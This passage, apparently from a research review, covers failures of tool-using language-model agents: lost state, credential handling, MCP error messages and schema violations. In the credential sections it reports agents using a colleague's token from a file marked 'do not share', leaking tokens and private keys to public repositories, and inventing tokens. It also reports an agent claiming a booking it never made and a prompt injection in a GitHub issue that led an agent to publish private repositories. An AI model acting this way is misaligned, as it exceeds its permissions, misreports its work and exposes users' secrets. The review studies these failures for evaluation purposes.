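They fitted the full model anyway. It estimated the severity at 0.92 for one model and 0.73 for the other, although the scoring rule had already fixed the true value at 1. The usual checks on the fit showed no problem.

If Llama 3.1 8B had a 57.2% chance of getting each call right, the same formula would give an average loss of 62% over six calls, not far below the measured 68.6%. The measured loss therefore comes mostly from frequent errors and strict scoring, and is weak evidence of how well the model performs after a mistake.

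Noorain and colleagues rescored the saved outputs, counting a call as correct if it properly continued from the number the agent actually had. Severity fell to 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 for ALLaM 2 7B. Earlier errors still made later calls somewhat worse, but Llama mostly applied the rule to the wrong number about as well as it had to the right one. An annotator who counted each of those calls as a new failure would greatly overstate the number of separate mistakes.

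These estimates are rough, with 89% intervals of 0.02 to 0.27 for Llama and 0.07 to 0.50 for ALLaM, which tended to apply the even-odd rule backwards. The agent also only had to copy a number from the previous result, which is easier than preparing arguments for most real tools. But an agent in a shopping app can look up an order ID again if it doubts it, which these tasks don't allow. Noorain and colleagues argue that other benchmarks will have the same scoring problem if they compare calls with a fixed list, but they have not tested this.

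### Missing and wrong changes in Thinkingbox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses a test environment called Thinkingbox to check business records for the consequences of such errors. The tests cover 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows company policies, and changes records through tools. A program then checks for missing, wrong and extra changes, and 30 tasks also have requirements for the final reply. Each model tried every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times.

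Fixed rules give each failed run one label, based on its messages, tool calls and results. The table shows each label's average share of failures across 14 models and its share for the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Label | What happened | Average | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | The agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition | 79.9% | 62.5% |
| Wrong state update | A change went through but left the records wrong | 10.3% | 22.5% |
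| Incomplete user resolution | The agent attempted changes but left the conversation unresolved or contradictory | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| No state-changing action | The agent found the information but never made the required change | 2.9% | 1.4% |

The shares for missing and wrong changes don't measure how often agents lose track of state, because an agent can update the wrong booking after losing the right ID or after misunderstanding a policy. The tool-usage label covers both agents that carried on as if a failed action had succeeded and agents that saw the error but couldn't fix it. To separate these, a program could find runs in which the agent tried to make a required change and never succeeded, and a judge could check whether the agent later described the change as done.

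The shares are also a poor guide to how often each problem occurs. Qwen3.5-9B failed 94% of its attempts, so wrong updates ended about 21% of all its attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the figure was 0.7%.

### Whether a longer context would cure state loss

With a longer context, the scaffold wouldn't have to remove facts, and the truncation experiments show how much this can matter. Keeping the full history can also work better than retrieving selected parts of it. In *Beyond Semantic Organization*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on MemoryArena, where later decisions depend on earlier ones. The agent completed 33.3% of the shopping tasks with its full history, but between 11.3% and 20.7% when it used one of six systems that store the past as separate entries and retrieve the most relevant ones. In one run, the retrieved entries covered products the agent had considered but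 not the one it had bought, so it then chose an item that didn't match its purchase.

But the full history was not the best input. MAGE, the system Chen, Lai and colleagues built, keeps the history as a tree. It summarises each completed subgoal and checks the summary against the record. If it finds an error, it returns the agent to an earlier point and starts a new branch, so the failed steps stay out of the main history.

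| MemoryArena tasks | Full history | MAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| Group travel planning | 5.2% | 15.2% |
| Web search | 48.4% | 56.6% |

MAGE also used about a third fewer tokens on the shopping tasks. Without its summaries, its success rate fell to 32.0% on shopping and 8.5% on travel, even though the agent then had more of the raw history. MAGE's checks also had to cover longer records, so context length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a full history keeps every failed attempt and false statement along with the useful facts, and the agent has to tell them apart.

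An agent can also fail when it has its full history. GPT-5.6 Luna failed about 16% of its AppWorld attempts under this condition, although its longest input averaged only 12,500 tokens. A longer context may itself cause some errors. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with a corrected history fell from 70.0% in one-call tasks to 54.3% in eight-call tasks, a drop that Noorain and colleagues attribute to the growing context. However, they also report that errors with the corrected history stayed roughly level from step to step in six-call tasks, so the drop may have another cause.

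For a small model on a personal computer, a longer context also takes memory that may not be available. The alternative is to store facts outside the model's input. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes coding agents that keep drafts and other work in files and can resume from them after the context resets. *FlowState* (2026) describes a system that stores earlier results in full and gives the model an index with an identifier and short summary for each. Such a store can return an access token or order ID exactly, but only if the agent looks it up, and an agent that wrongly treats an order as already cancelled has no reason to check.

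## Mishandling credentials

A credential is anything that proves to a service who is calling it, such as a password or an access token. Many agents fail because they can't log in or don't stay logged in, and whether they recover can depend on the wording of an error message. Agents also use credentials that belong to someone else, or copy credentials to places where others can read them. An agent can do either and still complete the task, so researchers who study only failed runs will miss these cases.

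### Logging in to an AppWorld app

AppWorld agents often get a worked example of a login in their standing instructions. In the version that *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) uses, the agent logs in to the music app as follows:

1. It reads the documentation for `spotify.login`.
2. It calls `supervisor.show_account_passwords()`, which returns the passwords for all the user's apps, and picks the entry whose `account_name` is `spotify`.
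3. It looks up the user's email address, which serves as the username.
4. It logs in and stores the access token in a variable.
5. It passes the token as the `access_token` argument in later calls to the app.

*PEARL* (2026) uses almost the same example, in which the documentation for a later call describes `access_token` as the token from the Spotify login. A token works only in the app that issued it, so an agent that also needs Venmo has to log in to Venmo and keep a second token.

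Something can go wrong at every step:

| Step | Error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong account | The agent picks another app's password or another person's login |
| 3 | Wrong username | It gives an email address where the app expects something else |
| 4 | No login | It calls an account function before it has a token |
| 5 | Invented placeholder | It passes a made-up string as the token |
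| 5 | Token for another app | It passes the Spotify token to Venmo |
| 5 | Lost token | It had the right token but no longer has access to it |
| 5 | Expired session | It passes the right token after the token has run out |
| 5 | Missing permission | The token is valid, but the account may not perform this action |

Most of these errors lead to a rejected call, but an agent can log in to the wrong person's account without any warning. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tests this with a shared store of logins from 99 AppWorld users. A search puts the most relevant entries into the agent's input. The agent should use a login only if it belongs to the person who set the task, and otherwise fetch that person's password from the supervisor app. The test involves no attacker. The app being accessed accepts any valid login, so the agent has to check the owner itself.

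The right username can also be hard to guess. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), agents practise on tasks they generate and collect advice for later runs. One tip is to try the user's phone number if the phone app rejects the email address. This may be the same obstacle that stopped the agents in Cemri and colleagues' example of information withholding. Another is that using one app's token in a different app will cause a 401 error, the standard web code for a missing or invalid login.

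In a run from *JudgeMix* (2026), the agent had received an error showing that the login call takes a `username`. Instead of fixing the login, it requested the user's account details and passed the email address as `user_id`. The app rejected this second call because it accepts only `access_token`. An annotator could reasonably label the rejected call either a schema violation or a credential failure.

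Agents may invent a token when they have no record of the one they need. McClendon and colleagues observed this in one of their repairs, in which a second copy of Qwen3-8B corrected the agent's code without seeing the history. On the hardest tasks, the second copy could fill in placeholder tokens and user IDs. An agent might also copy a fake token from the worked example. The instructions that Min and colleagues reproduce include a warning that the example's values are only for demonstration.

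An agent that keeps its token in a Python variable is less likely to lose it, but the token can still expire. Min and colleagues' summary prompt describes AppWorld's tokens as short-lived, so an agent on a long run may have to log in again even if it hasn't lost its token. *PORA* (2026) instructs its agents to store the password list in a variable, select the entry by `account_name`, and pass its password field to the login call without retyping it. These instructions should prevent several of the other errors.

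### How the error message affects recovery

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside services. A program called an MCP server offers a service's functions as tools and returns their results or error messages. Developers often write the error messages for other developers, who can open a terminal or edit a settings file, but an agent that can only call tools cannot do either.

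Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, measured how agents respond to error messages. They took multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, replayed the correct calls up to a chosen point, and made the next call fail with one of six error texts. The agent then continued from the saved state until it ended its turn or had made eight tool calls. It counted as recovered if every service ended in the same state as after the correct calls.

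The researchers built 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. They ran each of five OpenAI models three times on every combination of scenario and text, for a total of 15,120 runs.

In the expired-credential scenarios, the agent had logged in earlier in the conversation but no longer had a session. To recover, it had to call the login tool with the same username and password and then repeat the failed call. The table gives the six texts for a scenario in which the agent was creating a support ticket. The recovery rates are averages over the five models and all 24 expired-credential scenarios.

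| Text | Wording in the ticket scenario | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Generic notice | "Operation failed." | 61% |
| Cause | "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." | 82% |
| Correct step, first wording | Cause, then "Please re-authorize to continue." | 84% |
| Correct step, second wording | Cause, then "Call ticket_login first." | 84% |
| Wrong step the agent could take | Cause, then "Call close_ticket first." | 81% |
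| Step the agent could not take | Cause, then "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" | 45% |

The terminal command cut recovery almost in half, and agents that got it did worse than agents that got no explanation. Naming the login tool made little difference to recovery compared with stating the cause. It mainly reduced the number of tool calls per run, from 3.25 to 2.89.

The effect of the command varied widely between models:

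| Model | Cause only | With terminal command | Loss (points) | With login tool named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 | 88% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models, had by far the biggest drop. It failed to recover in 68 of its 72 runs with the command. In 48 of those failed runs, its final message left the repair to the user, for example by asking them to sign in again, although it had the login tool. The average for the other four models also fell, from 84% to about 55%.

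Xu and Wu call this behaviour literal compliance and connect it with guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic, which describes the newest models as giving written instructions more weight than earlier ones did. OpenAI's guidance also describes GPT-6 Astra as quicker to hand work back for review. Either tendency could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The command also belongs to a Reddit tool and wouldn't have restored a ticket service's login even in a terminal, so some agents may have stopped because the message made no sense.

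All five are commercial models, so the size of the effect on an 8-billion-parameter model is unknown. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, lost less than GPT-6 Sol and Astra, which suggests that small models aren't necessarily the most sensitive to this kind of message.

Developers who can't change a server's messages can remove the suggested step before the agent reads them. Xu and Wu used a short prompt to have GPT-6 Luna do this. Recovery after the terminal command rose from 45% to 82%, the same rate as when the message gave only the cause. Recovery barely changed when the deleted step had been correct.

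The filter was less exact on real messages. GPT-6 Luna removed the suggested step from 752 of the 764 messages where the step could be separated from the cause, but it left the rest of the wording unchanged in only 548. Filtering all 949 messages with a suggested step cost nine cents.

### Why a malformed call is different

For four of the other six failure types, the wording of the message hardly mattered:

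| Text | Wrong unit or format | Required field left out | Wrong tool | Resource not found | No permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic notice | 83% | 86% | 80% | 98% | 0% | 59% |
| Cause | 79% | 88% | 81% | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| Correct step, first wording | 82% | 88% | 82% | 97% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct step, second wording | 82% | 88% | 81% | 97% | 53% | 88% |
| Wrong step the agent could take | 81% | 87% | 81% | 99% | 0% | 66% |
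| Step the agent could not take | 81% | 86% | 81% | 98% | 0% | 8% |

In the first four types of failure, the mistake is in the agent's own call. If the agent enters "40 gallons" when a car's fueling tool requires a number, it can find the problem by comparing its call with the schema, even if the error message is only "Operation failed."

An agent whose session has expired can't find the problem by inspecting its call, because the call is correct and may have worked a minute earlier. The change happened inside the service, so the error message is the agent's main evidence of what went wrong. If the message also includes a suggested repair, the agent has little to check it against.

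The last two types are harder to interpret because the experiment's rules differ from those of most real services. An agent that lacked permission to use a tool could gain that permission by logging in again with the same credentials. That would rarely work elsewhere, so an agent that stops instead of logging in again is behaving sensibly.

The simulated rate limit also enforced no wait, so repeating the call immediately succeeded. Agents that were told only "Operation failed." often retried and recovered. Agents that were told about the limit usually stopped, and so did those that read GitHub's wording, "Wait before retrying." Recovery rose to 88% when the message named the call to repeat, but a real service might have rejected many of those calls.

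### Error messages in 150 servers

Xu and Wu also examined the source code of 150 widely used MCP servers to see how common such messages are. They collected up to 30 error messages from each, 3,001 in total, and had OpenAI's Codex agents label them.

| Messages | All errors | Credential, permission and rate-limit errors |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,001 | 209 |
| Include a next step | 949 | 128 |
| Next step depends on who is calling | 477 | 99 |

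A step depends on the caller if it is right only under conditions that the server can't detect, such as whether the caller has a terminal. An agent with only MCP tools couldn't carry out 93 of the 99 such steps in the last column. Those 93 steps were changing a configuration (55), visiting a web page (24), running a terminal command (13) and waiting (1). For credential errors alone, 62 of the 67 suggested steps required a configuration change, a web page or a terminal.

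Only 12 of those 62 cases, from five servers, involved a server with a tool that could have fixed the login, so the experiment reproduces a fairly uncommon situation. In the other 50 cases, an agent without a terminal or browser could not fix the login through that server, and asking the user for help was the right response. AppWorld is closer to the experiment, because its agents can always fetch the password and log in again.

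### One label for different causes

The 46 credential failures that GPT-4o counted for Qwen3-8B could therefore include lost tokens and unhelpful messages. On real services, the server may also be at fault.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, sorted 833 fault reports from public code repositories. Their security category has three parts, and they asked 55 developers of MCP servers whether they had met each one:

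| Fault | Examples | Developers who had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Missing login header, expired or malformed token | 55% |
| Token validation | The server misjudges whether a token was meant for it, or forwards it unchecked | 42% |
| Authorisation | The server doesn't check whether the caller may use a tool | 40% |

If a server drops a valid token before it reaches the service, the agent gets the same rejection as if it had never sent one. A server that is missing an authorisation check carries out a call it should refuse, and the run may succeed.

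The survey figures are only a rough guide to how common these faults are. Invitations went to about 1,200 people, and those who had struggled with such faults may have been more likely to reply. The two researchers who classified the reports agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.94, but some of their examples are unconvincing. They cite the same GitHub issue as an example of missing login headers, a model provider with no available models, and a server that didn't limit requests.

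Sometimes the agent causes a login problem by choosing the wrong tool. In *APEX-SWE*, Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on software engineering tasks. In one integration task, which involved connecting several services, GPT-5.1 Codex had to collect completed issues from a project tracker and upload a report. The MCP tools would have handled the login automatically, but the model wrote its own web requests instead.

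The agent then spent more than 60% of its 83 turns on 403 errors, which mean that the server refused a request. It also tried wrong names for the workspace. Finally, it wrote a script that reported "0 completed issues", and the run failed all six tests.

Kottamasu and colleagues sort failures on the integration tasks into four categories, none of which is about credentials:

| Category | Share | Typical problem |
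|---|---|---|
| Insufficient verification | 52% | The agent never tests its work, skips the final check or stalls |
| Bad environment understanding | 22% | It bypasses the tools it has |
| Specification non-compliance | 14% | It misses an exact requirement, such as an email template |
| Execution failure | 12% | It sends malformed tool calls |

They use the tracker run as an example of bad environment understanding. GPT-4o, using McClendon and colleagues' categories, would probably have labelled it a credential failure. The first label describes the decision that led to the trouble, and the second describes how the agent spent most of its turns.

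To separate these causes, researchers could first resend the rejected call with a token they know is valid. If the service still rejects it, the server or the account's permissions are probably at fault. If the service accepts it, they could restart the agent from the same point with a clearer message, as Xu and Wu did. An agent that recovers only with the clearer message has a different problem from one that doesn't log in again even then.

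### Exposing and overusing credentials

An agent that logs in successfully can still mishandle the credential afterwards. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) studied this for the AI Safety Institutes of Korea and Singapore in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They gave three large models 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for new employees or handling refunds, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own test environment and ran each model ten times on every task, for 720 runs across both institutes.

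The tasks covered five risks: failing to recognise sensitive data, sending information to the wrong audience, breaking a data-handling policy, retrieving or sharing more than the task requires, and opening records outside the task. For each task, another language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the work correctly and handled the data safely. Its answers matched those of human reviewers on 99.3% of the criteria the reviewers checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

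Two tasks show how much correctness and safety can differ. In one, the agent looked up security vulnerabilities, filed issues and wrote a report, using records that contained passwords and tokens. In the other, it moved build and deployment settings, which contained deployment tokens and private keys, from a private code repository to a public one. The table gives the range of results across the three models in Korea's environment.

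| Task | Correctness criteria met | Runs that met every safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Security report | 97.1–100% | 10% |
| Move to a public repository | 81.4–100% | 0–10% |

These figures don't give the share of runs that exposed a credential, because the sensitive material also included server addresses and network details, and a run counted as fully safe only if the agent met every criterion. Baek and colleagues report that agents usually recognised obvious secrets such as passwords and API keys but did worse when the context was less clear. On a technical support task, for example, some agents included a customer's access tokens in an email to an engineer at the same company.

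Overuse is a different problem, in which the agent uses a credential it has no right to use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has a rubric for agents that use a colleague's token when their own stops working. In a constructed example, an agent can't upload code because its token has expired, so it uses a colleague's token that it finds in a file marked "do not share". Under the rubric, this is severe. A test that checked only whether the code was uploaded would count it as a successful recovery.

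Attackers can exploit the same access. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, examined five security incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials and derived four classes of weakness:

| Weakness | Meaning | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient secrets | The agent and other programs on the machine can read a credential that works from anywhere | Malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines |
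| Controls inside the agent | Safeguards run in the same process that they are meant to restrain | Settings files in a code repository bypassed agents' trust prompts |
| Over-broad scope | A credential permits more than the task needs, or lasts longer | An agent followed instructions hidden in a public GitHub issue and published the contents of private repositories |
| Missing attribution | A service can't distinguish the agent's actions from its user's | None of the five has this as its listed root cause |

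These classes describe how people store and limit credentials, so they can apply even if the agent makes no mistake. The Nx attackers, for instance, took credentials straight from developers' machines. Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so they don't show how common each weakness is. However, Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers which suggests that long-lived credentials are widespread. Of those servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that can issue limited, temporary tokens.

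### Why studies of failed runs miss these problems

Most failure taxonomies start from failed runs, so annotators never read a run that succeeds while publishing a token. Checking the final state doesn't necessarily help. If an agent is asked to move a settings file to a public repository, the file is supposed to be there, and a test will find the tokens only if it searches its contents. In AppWorld, an agent that reads the wrong person's data may change nothing in the databases, so a test could detect the mistake only if the agent's answer is wrong.

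The instructions for AppWorld agents include worked examples in which the agent retrieves the passwords for all the user's apps when it needs only one. The benchmark doesn't penalize this, although Baek and colleagues would probably count it as retrieving more than the task requires.

A failed run can also make an agent look safer than it is. An agent that never opens the file with the passwords can't leak them, but that doesn't show it would protect them. Baek and colleagues therefore mark a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never reached the relevant step. They marked 19.1% of one model's safety criteria on the Korean tasks this way.

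It can be hard to tell whether an agent handled credentials safely or whether the criterion didn't apply. In one run, an agent read only the titles of issues whose text contained secrets. The LLM judge counted this as safe handling, while the human reviewer considered the criterion not applicable.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri's taxonomy includes privacy leaks among its impacts, so it could cover exposed credentials, but only if annotators also labelled successful runs. Researchers could automate part of this work by planting unique fake tokens in the test data and searching every outgoing message and published file for them. This would catch copied tokens but not an agent that logs in as the wrong person. Detecting that requires a log of whose credential each call carried, which *Whose Credential Is It?* records.

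## Calls that violate an API's schema

A service can reject a call from an agent with a valid login because the call doesn't match the tool's schema. A program can detect the mismatch before the call is sent, or prevent the model from writing such a call. But a call that fits the schema can still be wrong, and the smallest models often fail because they make no call at all. Published figures for invalid calls range from 0% to 45%, largely because the studies use different agents and tasks and count different things.

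### How one call can fail

Suppose a user asks an agent to book meeting room 12 for an hour on 9 March 2027, if the room is free. The agent has tools for listing free rooms, booking a room and cancelling a booking. The booking tool needs three arguments:

`book_room(room_id: integer, date: string, minutes: 30, 60 or 90)`

The right call is `book_room(room_id=12, date="2027-03-09", minutes=60)`. The table shows errors the agent can make and whether a schema checker (a program that compares each call with the specification) would catch each one.

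| Level | What the agent does | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| No call | Writes "I've booked room 12 for you" | No |
| Unparseable text | Leaves out the closing quotation mark and bracket | Yes |
| Non-existent tool | Calls `reserve_room` | Yes |
| Existing but wrong tool | Calls `cancel_room` with valid arguments | No |
| Wrong or missing argument name | Writes `room=12` | Yes |
| Wrong type | Writes `room_id="twelve"` | Yes |
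| Right type, wrong value | Writes `room_id=21` | No |
| Correct call at the wrong time | Books the room before checking that it is free | No |

The checker catches more errors when the schema is stricter. This schema accepts any string as a date, so `date="soon"` would pass. But it lists the permitted booking lengths, so the checker would reject a booking of 45 minutes even though 45 is an integer.

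*Mem-α* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B kept sending `semantic_memory` for an argument that accepted only `semantic`, `core` and `episodic`. The researchers then changed the schema to accept the longer names. Qwen3-8B still scored lower than the smaller Qwen3-4B, which had handled both versions, so the rejected values were not its only problem.

Detecting a missing call requires a different check. A program could search the finished run for a successful `book_room` call, but it would need data showing that the task required one.

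### Forcing a call to fit the schema

A scaffold can prevent most schema violations through constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a probability distribution *p* over all the tokens it knows. Before each choice, a program works out the set *V* of tokens that could still lead to a valid call. It removes the other tokens and rescales the rest:

*p*′(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / (sum of *p*(*v*) over all *v* in *V*) if *y* is in *V*

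*p*′(*y*) = 0 otherwise

After `room_id=`, for instance, the model can generate only digits, so it can't write "twelve". This constraint rules out every error marked "yes" in the table, except calls cut off by the reply's length limit. If the scaffold requires a call at every turn, it also rules out replies without a call, but then the agent can't ask the user a question unless there is a tool for asking. The model can still call the wrong tool, pass the wrong value or make a call at the wrong time.

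Constrained decoding can also turn a visible error into a hidden one. Suppose the user asks for "the blue room" and the agent doesn't know its number. Without the constraint, it might write `room_id="blue"`, get an error and look up the number. With the constraint, it has to write digits, and it may make them up. The call then succeeds and books the wrong room.

Agents are much better at noticing errors that produce an error message. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first few steps of a task, with an error in the last one, and scored whether the next reply recognised the error and corrected it. The table gives scores out of 100 for a small model and a large one.

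| Error in the previous call | Recognised, Qwen2.5-7B | Recognised, GPT-4o | Corrected, Qwen2.5-7B | Corrected, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing but wrong tool | 28 | 23 | 38 | 59 |
| Non-existent tool | 97 | 98 | 58 | 70 |
| Wrong or missing argument name | 97 | 80 | 86 | 93 |
| Wrong argument value | 93 | 86 | 85 | 90 |

Calling the wrong tool with valid arguments often returns a normal result, while the other errors usually trigger an error message. The wrong values in this test must mostly have been ones that the tool rejected. A wrong value that the tool accepts, such as room 21 instead of room 12 in a booking, would probably be as hard to notice as a wrong tool. Small models' scores also vary a good deal. Ministral-8B, for example, scored 70 for recognising non-existent tools but only 24 for wrong argument names. GPT-4o generated many of the errors and some of the tools' replies,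 so the scores may not apply exactly to errors that agents make themselves.

Asking for a format in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In *TOOLSCAN*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that models made more format errors when they had to write calls in a structured format such as JSON than in a looser one. They suspect that the extra punctuation and spacing take up tokens the model could have used for the task, but they didn't test this.

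### Where taxonomies draw the lines

ToolScan was an early attempt to replace a single success rate with separate error counts. It has 150 queries in ten kinds of environment, such as films, patents and spaceflight, and seven error patterns. CriticTool has five patterns, which its creators found by running models on four existing benchmarks. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, looked only at how agents fill in arguments, and also have five categories. The three taxonomies divide the same errors quite differently:

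| Error | Kokane and colleagues | Huang, Fang and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | Insufficient API calls | None | None |
| Unparseable text | Invalid format | None | None |
| Non-existent tool | Incorrect function name | Tool hallucination | None |
| Existing but wrong tool | Insufficient API calls | Tool selection | None |
| Missing required argument | Incorrect argument value | Parameter key | Missing information |
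| Invented argument name | Incorrect argument name | Parameter key | Hallucinated name |
| Wrong type | Incorrect argument type | Parameter value | Specification mismatch |
| Right type, wrong value | Incorrect argument value | Parameter value | Task deviation |

Each taxonomy has one more category. ToolScan's covers repeated calls, and CriticTool's covers environment errors such as timeouts. Xiong and colleagues use theirs for redundant information, meaning valid arguments that the user didn't ask for. In one of their examples, an agent limits a job search to the United States although the user named no country. None of the three has a general category for a correct call made at the wrong time.

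A schema checker can catch a missing required argument or a wrong type, but not a plausible wrong value. ToolScan puts missing required arguments and plausible wrong values under "incorrect argument value", and CriticTool groups wrong types with plausible wrong values. A developer deciding what to repair therefore can't tell from the totals alone how many of these errors a checker would prevent.

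Many of the invented names in ToolScan are sensible English. For example, a film search takes the arguments `startyear`, `endyear` and `minimdb`, but a Llama model wrote `releasestart`, `releaseend` and `imdbrating`. Another model sent the text `"True"` where the tool needed the logical value `True`. ToolScan's scaffold checks each call's format, tool name, argument names and argument types before running it. If a check fails, the scaffold gives the agent the correct options. Models succeeded more often with this feedback and tended to repeat the same mistakes without it.

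Training for function calling made a large difference even in 2024. The table gives the success rate and, for three of the patterns, the share of calls without that error.

| Model | Success | No wrong argument name | No wrong type | No format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| xLAM-7B, trained for function calling | 64% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 42% | 49% | 71% |
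| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | 12% | 15% | 10% |

The scores for the weakest models don't measure separate problems. If 90% of Mixtral 8x7B's calls had a format error and 85% had a wrong type, at least 75% had both. A checker can't read an argument's type in a call it can't parse, so unparseable output probably counted as several types of error at once.

Later papers don't always describe ToolScan accurately. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) attributes a different list of seven patterns to ToolScan, including "Tool Output Hallucination" and "Invalid Intermediate Reasoning", neither of which is in the original.

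### What leads an agent to fill in the wrong arguments

Xiong and colleagues also tested where argument errors come from. They derived their categories from the trajectories of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, and revised them until three annotators reached a kappa above 0.9. They then collected 600 correct trajectories from each of four models and disturbed the agent's input in 15 ways:

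| Input | Disturbances |
|---|---|
| Tool document | Remove the descriptions of required arguments; remove examples; substitute another tool's descriptions; state wrong types; swap two descriptions; change the order |
| User query | Remove the first detail; remove the last detail; replace details with complicated phrases; add similar but irrelevant details |
| Tool result | Make field names meaningless; add a prefix to IDs; write field names in camel case; write them with underscores; break the JSON |

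Any difference from the arguments in the original trajectory counted as an error if it fitted one of the five categories. The next table shows the most informative results as percentages of the 600 cases.

| Disturbance | Error | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State wrong types | Specification mismatch | 23.2 | 24.0 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Remove argument descriptions | Missing information | 9.7 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 5.3 |
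| Remove the last detail of the query | Task deviation | 58.8 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 44.3 |
| Write field names in camel case | Task deviation | 19.0 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Wrong types in the document had the clearest effect on specification mismatches, which no other disturbance pushed above 7.3% in any model. But an agent that reads "string" in the document and sends a string has followed its instructions. A schema checker that relied on the same faulty document would accept the call, and the tool would then reject it.

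When the user's request left out a detail, the agents often made one up. The resulting call usually fits the schema, so the agent gets no warning. Sometimes the agents instead used another tool to look up the missing detail.

Changing the style of field names (last row) should hardly matter, yet about a fifth of the GPT models' calls departed from the original task. Xiong and colleagues report no control in which the models ran again on unchanged input, so much of that fifth may be ordinary variation between runs. The table's raw figures therefore probably overstate how many task deviations the disturbances caused. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, removing the argument descriptions had no clear effect, because several other disturbances led to just as much missing information.

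Invented argument names stayed below 4% under every disturbance, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that these errors come mainly from the model itself. That is plausible, but none of the disturbances changed the argument names in the document, so the agents always had the right names available. An AppWorld agent that skips the documentation has to guess the names, so it could easily invent them much more often.

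In one example of such guessing, an agent looking up worldwide search trends for "Bitcoin" set the region to `world`, which the tool rejected. It tried `COUNTRY`, and the tool returned an instruction to change a different argument, the data type. The agent instead changed the region again, to `US`, and gave up when that failed too. More than half of the study's failed cases contained more than one kind of argument error.

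### Calls that small models never make

Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, gave 14 models the job of matching invoices with database records. Half of the 1,980 test cases supplied the invoice as an image and half as text. The agents had one tool to read text from images, one to query the database and one to update it. For each tool, the taxonomy has four error types:

| Error type | Definition |
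|---|---|
| Not initialised | The agent doesn't invoke the tool properly |
| Arguments mismatch | The tool runs with wrong or invalid arguments |
| Error | The arguments are valid, but the tool returns an error |
| Result mismatch | The tool works, but its output makes a later step fail |

This gives 12 categories. The results below are for the Qwen2.5 models with 4-bit weights. The error counts add up to the number of failed cases, so each failure seems to have exactly one label.

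| Model | Success | Not initialised | Arguments mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 13.9% | 1,644 | 60 |
| 7B | 57.3% | 821 | 24 |
| 14B | 96.6% | 65 | 2 |
| 32B | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 72B | 95.1% | 97 | 0 |

"Not initialised" covers more than 95% of the failures at every model size that had any. Most of these failures weren't schema violations, although the category's full definition mentions malformed calls, wrong tool names and invalid parameter structures. The team inspected 200 of the failures from three small models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Functionary-Small. About 32% were malformed calls, and in about 68% the agent hadn't made the call at all. For instance, the 7B model sometimes stated a payment amount in a sentence when asked to query the database.

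For the 3B model, missing calls made up about 89% of the inspected failures. If that share held for all 1,644 failures, only about 180 were malformed calls, or 9% of the model's test cases. Constrained decoding would therefore fix few of the failures unless the scaffold also made the agent call the tool. Nearly all of the model's failures came at the last tool, the database update, so a check that kept the run from ending without an update could help more.

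The 7B model failed earlier, mostly at reading the image or querying the database. The labelling partly explains its low count of failed updates (37, against 1,637 for the 3B model), because a run that stops at the first tool can't also count as a failed update.

Success rises steeply between 7B and 14B parameters, but the study covers one narrow job, and size is not the only influence. Functionary-Small, which its developers built for function calling, succeeded in 7.5% of cases, far fewer than the slightly smaller Qwen model. The 7B model's success rate also varied with the hardware, from 49.3% to 58.5% across three machines, even with random sampling turned off. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for service agents, Llama 3.1 8B has a format error rate of 44.33%, compared with 0.00% for Qwen3-8B and 1.48% for the larger Qwen3-32B.

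### Why the rates differ so much between studies

The share of failures or errors that count as invalid calls varies enormously:

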